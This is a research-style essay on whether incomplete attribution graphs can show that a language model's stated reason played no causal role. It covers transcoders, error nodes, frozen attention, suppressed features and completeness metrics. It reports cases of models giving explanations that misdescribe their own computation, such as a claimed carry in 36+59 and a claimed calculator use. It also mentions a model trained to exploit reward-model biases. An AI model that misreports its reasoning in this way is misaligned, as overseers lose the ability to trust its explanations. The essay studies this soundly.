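# Whether incomplete attribution graphs can show that a stated reason played no causal role

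## What attribution graphs are and what the claim about stated reasons says

An attribution graph is a partial map of the steps by which a language model produced one piece of output from one prompt. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how to build the graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model. Several groups have since rebuilt the method for models with public weights, and according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, they reproduced many of the original findings.

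One use of attribution graphs is to check the reason a model gives when asked to explain an answer. The graphs leave out part of the model's computation, so a pathway from the reason to the answer can exist in the model without appearing in the graph. Some readers nevertheless conclude from a missing pathway that the reason played no causal role in producing the answer.

In the best-known case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for "95" instead shows one pathway that estimates the sum as near 92 and another that takes the final digits, 6 and 9, and returns a final digit of 5. Together they single out 95. The second pathway corresponds to part of the model's explanation, because it combines the 6 with the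 9, but nothing in the graph looks like carrying.

Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, cite this graph as evidence that models describe one procedure while using another. Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes a different case more bluntly. The model claimed to have worked out a cosine on a calculator, but the researchers' techniques revealed "no evidence at all of that calculation having occurred". The technical paper adds that the model may have done computation that the method cannot detect. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) automate a similar inference in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. They trace small graphs for selected words in each sentence of a model's reasoning, compare them with a representation of the written text, and treat a large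 mismatch as a sign that the text misdescribes the computation.

### How researchers build and read a graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and writes one new token at a time. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token position, which its layers update one after another. Attention layers move information between positions, and the attention pattern sets how much each position draws on earlier ones. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process the information within each position, using large collections of artificial neurons.

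Ameisen and colleagues chose not to build their graphs out of neurons, on the view that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They used features instead. A feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a concept people can name, such as Texas, or words that rhyme with "it". The features come from a transcoder, a trained substitute that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give the arithmetic. If *h* is the input to the layer, the transcoder first computes the feature activations

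z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

and then the predicted output

W_dec z + b_dec.

The matrices W and offsets b come from training, and f prevents negative activations. Training favours accurate predictions, while a penalty or the choice of f keeps most entries of z at zero. Researchers can then label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active.

A per-layer transcoder writes only to the layer it replaces, while a cross-layer transcoder also writes to all later layers. The cross-layer transcoder's prediction of an MLP layer's output is therefore the sum of contributions from features at that layer and earlier ones. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which at most a few hundred are typically active on a token.

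The replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of all its MLP layers. It keeps the original attention layers, but it is an imperfect copy. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it by adding back, at each layer and position, the exact difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalization steps (which rescale the numbers between layers) at the values the original model computed on that prompt. The resulting local replacement model matches the original's activations and outputs exactly, but only because the correction supplies whatever the transcoders missed. Ameisen and colleagues say this does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function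 at one point and diverges from it further away.

The attribution graph represents this repaired copy. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate next tokens, and error nodes, which hold the differences that the repair added back. An edge gives the direct linear effect of one node on another, calculated as the source's activation multiplied by a connecting weight. Positive edges increase the target's value, and negative edges decrease it. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so they influence the answer without the graph explaining what they contain. Hanna and colleagues warn that graphs may miss important mechanisms when a large share of the influence comes from error nodes.

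Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges, so researchers prune the nodes and edges with the least computed influence on the output. Then they group similar features by hand into "supernodes" and draw a diagram of a dozen or so boxes. Most published pictures are these simplified diagrams.

In the standard teaching example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas promote features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" promote a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features both promote "say Austin" features, which raise the output "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive connections to the "say Austin" features, bypassing Texas. The model seems to use both routes at once.

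Lindsey and colleagues then tested this account on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual activation. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

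Suppose the model had gone on to explain that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. That stated reason would have a counterpart in the graph, and the swap to California would be good evidence that the counterpart mattered. The carried 1 has no such node to suppress or swap. There is no obvious experiment for testing a missing pathway, as there is for one that appears in the graph, which is much of why the negative inference is harder to check than the positive one.

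### Reasons written before the answer and reasons written after it

A stated reason is a consideration presented in the model's text as the basis for its answer. Its position in the text matters a good deal.

If the model writes the reason before the answer, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, the words are part of the input when it produces the answer. The text itself can then be a cause, and altering it can test whether it was. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this with chains of invented facts, in which a model had to look up one made-up name after another and write down each intermediate result. They took the internal activations from a run in which one step had a different result and inserted them where the model had written the original step. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the final answer changed to the one implied by the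 altered step in about 77% of cases, compared with 11% when they inserted the same activations at a random place. Editing the written step, the more usual test, changed the answer in this way in 88% of cases.

The figure depends heavily on model and task. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it was 68% on chains of two look-ups and 30% on chains of six. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with the written reasoning constraining the answer more as the task became harder for the model. The two papers used different interventions and measures of difficulty, so I don't expect them to yield a single rate, but written steps clearly do sometimes determine the answer.

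Even when a model writes a reason before its answer, the consideration it expresses can affect the answer when the written text does not. The model might settle on an answer early because of that consideration, then write the reason down and make no use of the sentence. Deleting the sentence would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the consideration had already influenced it.

A reason written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it. Nodes in an attribution graph, as in the model itself, receive edges only from the same or earlier positions in the text, so we know this about any sentence that comes after "95" without needing a graph. The question worth testing is whether the model, while producing "95", did anything internally that amounts to carrying a 1, as the sentence says it did. Lindsey and colleagues give some independent reason to suspect a mismatch. They point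 out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learns to add by a separate process. That makes a mismatch unsurprising but does not show that one occurred.

One of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples is less clear-cut than the addition example, and probably more typical. They described a 45-year-old man with fatigue, growing shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and had the model name the one further symptom to ask about. It chose chest pain. It wrote afterwards that chest pain could indicate an acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), that its presence or absence would change the diagnosis, and that the condition is immediately life-threatening. The graph for "chest" contains features for acute coronary syndrome that promote the answer, but they receive only weak input from the listed symptoms. Lindsey and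 colleagues could not tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against the other, or whether the danger of the condition had any influence. Someone who assumed that anything not visible in the graph played no causal role would have answered no to both questions, but they left them open.

### Three meanings of "no causal role"

People who call a reason idle may mean any of three things, and the evidence that would settle one need not settle the others.

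The claim that a stated reason played no causal role may mean that removing the reason would change nothing. This is close to the standard that Barez and colleagues use when they call an assertion irrelevant if one can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer. An experiment can test this, but the result is hard to interpret if the model has more than one way to reach the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning, and they conclude that the model was not relying on the step. Yet they also describe backup routes that take over when another route fails. If those exist, the deletion shows only that the model could do without the step, and the model may still have used the step when it was there. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar point about mechanisms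 inside the model, calling necessity "a somewhat restrictive notion" because several mechanisms often contribute to one result in parallel.

A much stronger claim is that the reason contributes along no path at all, not even a redundant one or one whose effect something else cancels. A single path is enough to refute this claim, and a model often has several. The Dallas graph has a shortcut beside the route through Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues say they found parallel mechanisms in almost every prompt they investigated. Paths can also oppose each other. When the model completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, the features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying "9" and also feed the later steps that use 9 to reach 27. Someone who measured only the net effect of such features on some output could find very little, even if two sizeable contributions were nearly cancelling each other.

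Or they may mean that the effect exists but is too small to matter. This is often the most sensible meaning, but it requires a threshold and a measured size that is a guide to the real one. In another example, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to give answers that fit the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes. Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model said "Chocolate". In the graph, the pathway from the reward-model features to that answer was quite weak, and ordinary recipe features contributed more. Yet when the researchers applied negative steering to the reward-model features, the answer changed to "vegetables". Negative steering pushes features past zero, which is a stronger intervention than removing them, so the change may exaggerate their importance.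 Still, anyone who had dismissed the pathway because of its weak edges would have missed something that could decide the answer.

The strong claim, that a reason contributes along no path, implies the other two but does not follow from them. If a reason contributes along no path, removing it changes nothing and its effect is zero. A pruned graph leaves out parts because their effects are small, so by itself it can support at most the claim that the reason's effect is small.

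### The steps from a missing pathway to an idle reason

A reader of a pruned graph observes only that no feature labelled as the stated reason leads to the answer. The conclusion that the reason played no causal role is about the original model. Getting from the observation to the conclusion takes four steps, and each needs its own evidence, because a check that supports one step may not support the next.

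The reader first has to infer what the full graph contains from the pruned one. Pruning removes whatever has little computed influence, and drawing a diagram by hand removes more. Lindsey and colleagues describe their own diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". This gap is the easiest to close, since one can search the unpruned graph. But an unpruned graph can also leave features out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computed attributions for only the 7,500 most influential features, to keep the graphs to a manageable size, and then pruned the graphs for display.

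The next step is from the full graph to the local replacement model, which the graph describes only in part. By default, the graph includes only active features, but a consideration may work by keeping a feature switched off, in which case the feature that matters has no node. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point in a section heading: explanations of attribution graphs are not explanations of computational graphs. An attribution graph records how much each part influenced the others on one input, but one cannot run it on an input to get the output. Conclusions about the local replacement model therefore require changing things in the model itself, including things the graph omits.

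A finding about the local replacement model may not hold for the original model, and only experiments on the original can provide evidence that it does. The replacement model treats the errors and attention patterns as constants, but in the original they result from computation, which a reason could have influenced. If it did, the replacement model will contain the reason's effect without showing where it came from. The transcoder may also reach the right numbers by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, as well as Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other across layers. In the cross-layer graph, the chain had collapsed into features at the first layer and the mutual reinforcement was invisible. If the original model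 does use that chain and reinforcement, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how it works, however well the outputs match.

Even in a complete graph, the absence of a feature labelled as the reason would not show that the model had no representation of the reason. Labels are people's summaries of examples, and they can be wrong. While studying addition, Ameisen and colleagues at first labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". That mistake would matter to anyone asking which step of the sum the model had performed. A concept can also be spread across many narrow features. The same researchers collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no "say during" feature that was active on all of them. Someone searching for a single such feature would have missed that the model was about to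 say the word.

The sum is a favourable case for this step. There are only 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activity on all of them and see exactly what it responds to. If a feature were active only on sums that require a carry, the plot would show it. For the chest-pain answer, nobody can list every situation in which a condition is life-threatening, so the labels depend on someone's interpretation of a sample of texts.

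## Causal routes that an attribution graph cannot display

Even if every label in an attribution graph is correct and nobody has pruned anything, a stated reason can still have affected the answer by a route that the graph cannot show. Three such routes run through error nodes, attention patterns and inactive features. The graph cannot show them because of how researchers calculate its edges.

### What an edge measures

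Ameisen and colleagues define the edge from a source node s to a target node t as

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) the connecting weight. Nobody trains that weight directly. An active feature adds a fixed pattern to the model's list of numbers for its position, known as the residual stream, and a later feature responds to a pattern of its own in the same stream. What the source adds can pass straight up through the layers, or attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) can copy it to another position. Once the attention patterns are frozen, every such route multiplies the signal by constants. The weight is the sum, over all routes, of how much the source's contribution moves the target.

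Adding up the edges that enter a feature gives its pre-activation, h:

h(t) = sum of A(s→t) over all sources s

apart from any constant offset that the transcoder has learned. If edges of 4, 1.5 and −2 enter a feature, its pre-activation is 3.5. The feature then applies a threshold. In Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, a pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged and anything below it becomes zero. The answer has no threshold, so its score, which the model later converts into a probability, is simply the sum of its incoming edges.

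*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* calls the direct effects exact, given the frozen attention patterns and normalization. An unpruned graph accounts for the whole pre-activation of every feature in it, but only because an error node supplies whatever the transcoder missed. Each edge is also a total, so if one attention head carries a source's signal to the target with a positive sign and another carries it with a negative sign, the two can cancel and leave an edge of zero.

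### Effects hidden inside error nodes

Let y be the real output of an MLP layer and ŷ the transcoder's prediction of it. The local replacement model uses

ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y.

The first layer of the local replacement model receives the same input as the first layer of the original. Its attention pattern comes from the original run, and its corrected MLP output equals the original's, so the second layer also receives the same input as in the original, and so on up to the answer. This holds however inaccurate the transcoder is. If a transcoder predicted zero for every input, its error would be the full MLP output y, and the corrected model would still match the original in every activation and every score. Because the error correction guarantees this match, the match cannot be evidence about the model's mechanism.

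*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes two things a transcoder might do well. Reconstruction is how closely its output approximates the real MLP output. Replacement is how closely the whole model reproduces the original's predictions when transcoders replace the MLPs and no errors are added back. The paper gives more weight to replacement, arguing that a replacement model should explain behaviour on its own and should respond to changes as the original would. Adding the errors back does not guarantee either property.

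Addition problems like 36+59 may involve a causal route that attribution graphs miss. Neuronpedia's review of circuit tracing cites evidence that language models represent numbers in a helix-like shape and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition do not seem to recover that structure. They contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as the one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The review suggests that transcoders "shatter" geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information, not geometry. If so, the lookup in the graph for "95" may partly reflect how the substitute model adds. That calls for some caution in concluding from the graph that the original model uses a lookup, as well as in concluding that it does not carry the one.

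Invented numbers can illustrate the consequence for a stated reason. An answer has a score of 10, of which features contribute 6, error nodes 3 and tokens 1. Suppose the model did use the consideration that it later states as its reason, and that this consideration raised the score only through a part of one MLP layer's output that the transcoder missed. Removing the consideration from the original model removes that part of the output, and the score falls from 10 to 7. Removing it from the local replacement model leaves the score at 10. No transcoder feature responds to the consideration, so the features still contribute 6, and the error still contributes 3 because it is a stored constant from the original run.

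So the real effect is 3 and the effect in the local replacement model is 0. The graph shows the 3 points as an edge from an error node to the answer. But a reader can't trace the answer back past that node, or trace a path forward from the reason to the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for an office macro that would find passwords and send them out. The request's spelling and capitals were scrambled to disguise it. In the graph, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal features back to their origin. If the model had said that it refused because the macro would steal passwords, the graph would have contained no readable path from that reason to the refusal, but the missing path would have been weak evidence that the reason played no causal role.

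The malware case also complicates the figure of 3 in the invented example. The refusal features are ordinary features, so their edges to the output count towards the features' share, but whatever activated them is hidden among the errors. Similarly, some or all of the 6 points that seem to come from features could depend on errors in earlier layers.

Usually it is less obvious that something is missing. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a rhyming word before it starts the line that will end with it, but they found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that the transcoder may have failed to capture the planned words, or that the model may not always plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a similar puzzle in the Qwen-3 models, which had to choose between "is" and "are" before stating how many animals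 were left. Features for the number 1 were more common than features for larger numbers. The models may represent small numbers specially, or they may have features for larger numbers that the transcoders miss, and the paper leaves it unclear which. In both cases the researchers could compare many prompts. Someone with a single graph and a single absent reason has less evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

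Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to transcoders that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might know. Larger transcoders should therefore reduce the problem, though perhaps not eliminate it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an Alignment Forum post about a related technique, suggests that the error term might be irreducible.

### Why a small error can hide a large effect

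It is tempting to treat the error's contribution as a ceiling. If error nodes supply 3 of the 10 points, then surely a hidden reason is worth 3 points at most. This does not follow. Write e for the contribution that the errors make to the score. The effect that the local replacement model misses is

e(with the reason) − e(without the reason).

The graph contains only the value with the reason, since that is the prompt the researchers traced. It has no information about the other.

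Errors can also cancel. The total of 3 might consist of 8 points from the error at one layer and −5 from the error at another. A reason that acts only through the first error would then contribute 8 points. Readers can detect this by inspecting the error nodes separately, but cancellation within one error node is harder to detect. The node represents a long list of numbers, and its edge to the answer gives only their net contribution, so contributions of 8 and −8 from different parts of the list would produce no edge.

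Even without cancellation, an error can change by more than its current size. In the table's three invented cases, the transcoder makes the same prediction whether or not the reason is present. Its features therefore contribute 6 points throughout, and removing the reason has no effect in the local replacement model.

| Case | MLP contribution with the reason | MLP contribution without it | Transcoder's prediction, either way | Error shown in the graph | Real effect of the reason |
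|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error disappears | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| The error changes sign | 9 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| The graph shows no error | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The top row is the earlier example. In the middle row, the transcoder predicts 3 points too few when the reason is present and 4 too many when it is absent, so its predictions miss a 7-point effect even though the error with the reason present is only 3 points.

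In the bottom row, the transcoder is exactly right about this prompt and still misses the reason. This could happen if the reason nearly always occurred alongside some other cue in the training texts. The transcoder might learn to respond to the cue while the model responds to the reason, and their outputs would agree as long as the two occurred together. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a transcoder with zero error on its training distribution might still have learned a fundamentally different function, and have large errors on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

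Small errors are still some evidence that little is hidden, because a transcoder that is accurate on one prompt will often be accurate on a similar one. But a strict bound also requires knowing the error on the altered input and any effects that a change in the error would have in later layers. Measuring these requires running the original model without the reason. The bound is then unnecessary, because the change in the score gives the reason's effect directly.

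### Why the model attended where it did

An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from each position it can draw on, and the match between query and key determines how much weight each position receives. The head then copies information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An attribution graph shows the copying but treats the weights as fixed, so a reason that affected only the weights leaves no path in the graph.

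Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, so it shows only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out why the model attends to that word. In the standard account of such completions, the model does so because the word came after "Aunt", which is also the latest word in the prompt.

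Ameisen and colleagues' multiple-choice example is more relevant to stated reasons. The model is asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the list of options and to a feature for the tokens that follow "(B)". It does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. If the model had explained that it chose B because the war ended in 1945, the graph would not have shown a useful path from the date to the answer. Yet the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and their interventions showed that these features are crucial to the answer, so the pathway is missing because of the method used to build the graph.

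A simplified calculation shows how an attribution graph can miss an effect of this kind. Suppose each option adds 10 points, multiplied by its attention weight, to the score of its own letter. A "correct answer" feature on 1945 gives option B a weight of 0.9, so B gets 9 points. Without that feature, each of the three options would have a weight of one third, and B would get about 3.3 points. The feature therefore adds about 5.7 points to B's score in the original model. In the local replacement model, the weight is fixed at 0.9, so B still gets 9 points if the feature is removed.

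Words in the prompt can nearly disappear from a graph for the same reason. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has minimal influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it contributes mainly by shaping attention patterns. They report many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless", and they chose their published case studies partly to avoid this problem.

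The normalization denominators raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They divide the numbers in the residual stream by a measure of their overall size, so a component that writes a lot to the stream weakens everything already there. Ameisen and colleagues mention a conjecture that models use this to drown out old information without erasing it. If a consideration mattered because it weakened a competing one in this way, the graph would have no edge for that effect, because it treats the denominators as constants.

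### How far later work explains attention

Anthropic researchers published a partial remedy four months after the original method. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the formula for the score that a head gives to a pair of positions, before it converts its scores into weights:

score = x_q · W · x_k

Here x_q and x_k are the residual streams at the query and key positions, and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. If each stream is a sum of features, a constant and an error, multiplying out the product gives one term for each pair of components. A large positive term means that a particular pair of features, one at each position, contributed strongly to the head's attention. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph, so a reader knows which heads need explaining.

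In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the word "Sally", but only where those heads used them to decide where to attend. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". Because the change affected only the attention computation, the experiment is direct evidence of a causal route that the earlier graph could not contain.

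For the World War II question, they found that the heads favour positions with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They weakened these features on option B and strengthened them on A or C, and they regard the resulting changes in the model's answer as validation of this account. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for the question itself, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other positions. A reader asking whether the historical fact led to the answer could therefore see much more of the route, but would still have to guess at part of it.

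They also found a case in which attention determines which of two opposite answers the model gives. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Tracing back from either answer leads to features on the word "banana", which differ slightly between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers. The clear difference is in which heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set when it does not. Replacing yellow with red in the inputs to these heads was enough to turn "Yes" into "No". An ordinary attribution graph adds the heads together and treats their attention as fixed, so it omits the comparison that the answer depends on.

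Kamath and colleagues expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they report no clear evidence that it did so. They also found no clear evidence that the model computed the sum when asked whether 18+5=23. It seemed instead to detect that 18 and 23 are five apart. Like the missing carry, these are negative findings about intermediate steps, but they are more credible because the analysis covers attention and, for the banana, because the researchers could change the answer by intervening on the alternative mechanism. The model could still have used a second route that the method missed, so "no clear evidence" is about as strong a claim as the data allow.

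Another limit is that the method explains the score for each pair of positions, whereas the final attention weights depend on competition among all of them. A reason might increase attention to one word by lowering another word's score, and researchers currently have to look for such effects by hand. With a hundred active features at each of two positions, there are 10,000 feature pairs to examine for a single head. Errors in the two streams also enter the product, so part of a score can remain unexplained, just as part of an MLP output can.

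To work out which heads carry which edges, Kamath and colleagues also had to give up the original graphs' fully linear edges. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they used sparse autoencoders at every layer to make each edge span only one layer. Sparse autoencoders learn features by compressing and reconstructing the model's activations. Unlike transcoders, they do not replace the MLP, so edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt in question.

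Other groups have tried changing the attention layers. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2, a small older model, extra training that disabled most of its attention connections. Accounting for 90% of an edge took on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in the ordinary one. The resulting graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, and the ordinary model may have reached its answers differently.

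In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a substitute for the attention layer out of thousands of simpler heads, few of which are active at once. Their group, OpenMOSS, has since combined it with transcoders in what it calls Complete Replacement Models. When Neuronpedia published its review, nobody had reproduced the attention extension on open models. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that by April 2026 visitors to Neuronpedia could generate graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, with nodes for attention as well as for MLP features. Each attention node lists the features that contributed most to where it attended.

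This is an advance for anyone who wants to check a stated reason on a small open model. But a trained substitute now replaces attention as well as the MLP layers, and it may be wrong. Kamath and colleagues had tried a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers and found that its errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. Explaining more of the attention may therefore leave more of the model's other computation unexplained.

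### Features that stay switched off

The edge formula also misses effects that work by suppression. If a source feature is inactive, a(s) is zero, so every edge leaving it is zero regardless of the weights, and the default graph omits the feature. But something else in the prompt may have pushed the feature below its threshold.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Lindsey and colleagues' work on hallucination. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people, or for questions with known answers, suppress "can't answer" features. When the model gives an answer about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that recognizing the name kept the "can't answer" features off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that other parts of the prompt push a "can't answer" feature up by 5 and the recognized name pushes it down by 7. Its pre-activation is −2, so its activation is zero. Without the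 name, its activation would rise to 5, and if its weight on the answer is −2, the answer's score would fall by 10, but the graph would show neither the feature nor its suppression.

A carried 1 could in principle work the same way. The tens digits of 36 and 59 add to 8, and a mechanism might carry the 1 by suppressing features for numbers in the eighties. There is no evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, but if it did, the default graph for "95" would have no path for that effect.

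This gap is easier to close than those left by errors and frozen attention. The local replacement model still contains the inactive features, and they can become active when someone changes its activations, so experiments on it can reveal suppression that the graph omits. But it is hard to know which of tens of millions of inactive features to examine. Ameisen and colleagues compared a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin" and concentrated on features active in at least one of the two. They also suggest searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. A stated reason makes the search easier, because it often implies what the model would have said without that reason. One can write a second prompt in which the reason does not apply, see which features become active, and add them to the graph for the first prompt.

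Studying the weights between features directly, instead of individual prompts, does not necessarily avoid the problem. Many of those weights are noise, connecting features that are never active together. An obvious way to remove them is to keep only pairs that do occur together, but a feature that reliably suppresses another will seldom or never be active at the same time as it. Ameisen and colleagues warn that such a filter would discard the inhibitory connections that matter here.

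### What a missing path establishes

Paths should rarely be missing entirely from an unpruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that most weights between features in a smaller model were small, but a chain of small, nonzero edges is still a path. When readers say that a path is missing, they usually mean that its edges are weak or that they found no node for the reason. Weak edges are evidence about the size of an effect in the local replacement model. Finding no node shows only that no active feature was recognizable as the reason.

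If the graph contains nodes that represent the reason, but no chain of non-zero edges leads from any of them to the answer, then slightly changing the activations of those nodes would not change the answer's score in the local replacement model for that prompt. This conclusion is exact as long as the errors, attention patterns and normalization denominators are held at their original values and the change is too small to switch any other feature on or off.

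## How much of the model's computation is left unexplained

The more of a model's computation the transcoders miss, the weaker a missing path is as evidence that a stated reason played no causal role. Researchers' estimates of how much transcoders miss range from about 5% to about 75%, largely because the estimates are percentages of different things.

### How closely transcoders copy the model

Normalized reconstruction error compares the size of a transcoder's mistakes with the size of the outputs it should predict. With y the real MLP output and ŷ the prediction, a common definition is

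normalized error = (average of |y − ŷ|²) / (average of |y|²)

where |y|² is the sum of the squared entries of y. Some researchers subtract the mean output from y in the denominator, which turns the result into a share of variance. A perfect transcoder scores 0, and on the definition above one that always predicts zero scores 100%.

For their 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features and measured an error of about 11.5%, averaged across layers. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%, even though it used an average of 235 features per token, compared with 88 for the 18-layer model. These percentages compare squared lengths, so they can make the errors seem too small. An error with 21.7% of the output's squared length has about 47% of its length (√0.217), and an 11.5% error has about 34%.

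Another test is to run the replacement model without adding the errors back and see whether it still makes the same predictions. With the 10-million-feature transcoder, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts from the Pile, a large public text collection, leaving out its books. To exclude "boring" tokens, they kept only those that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

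That choice of tokens makes the test much harder than it would be on ordinary text. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with the base model it was made from. The two agreed on the most likely next token about 61% of the time, because many tokens are easy to predict. The test is also strict because one bad error anywhere in the replacement model can spoil the prediction. So 50% does not mean that the transcoder captures half of the computation, and it would be hard to say what fraction it does capture.

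A modest loss of predictive accuracy can also mean that much of the computation is missing. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Attribution graphs need such a substitute at every layer.

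Researchers can get a smaller error by explaining less of the model's computation. Hu and colleagues trained transcoders to predict only the difference that reasoning training had made to each MLP layer, and kept the base model's own MLPs running alongside. The combined model disagreed with the reasoning model's top choice on 13.6% of tokens with an average of 0.1 active features per token, and on 9.2% with an average of 10. These error rates are low, but the base MLPs still perform most of the computation, and nobody has decomposed them. When the researchers traced the model's tendency to write words such as "Wait", they found that about 5,600 features were necessary for it, but that it also depended largely on the base model's computation. If a model already used some consideration before its reasoning training, graphs of this kind might show very little of it.

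### The completeness and replacement scores

Reconstruction error treats every part of an MLP's output alike, whether or not it affects the answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also use two scores that weight each part of the graph by its influence on the answer.

The calculation begins with the edges entering each node. It drops their signs and rescales them to add up to 1. In the earlier example of a feature with incoming edges of 4, 1.5 and −2, these become shares of 53%, 20% and 27%. A matrix A holds the shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Squaring A gives the influence along paths of two edges, cubing it gives the influence along paths of three, and the total is

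B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The entry in the answer's row and a node's column is the node's influence on the answer along all paths. If the graph includes several candidate next tokens, their rows are averaged by probability.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores concisely. The replacement score is the fraction of paths, weighted by their strength, that run from the prompt's tokens to the answer entirely through features. It equals the chance that a random walk backwards from the answer ends at a token. At each node, the walk chooses among the incoming edges with probabilities equal to their shares, and it stops at a token or an error node because neither has incoming edges. The completeness score is the share of each node's inputs that comes from features or tokens, averaged over nodes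 in proportion to their influence on the answer.

Suppose an answer gets 60% of its input from one feature, 20% directly from a token and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its own input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is

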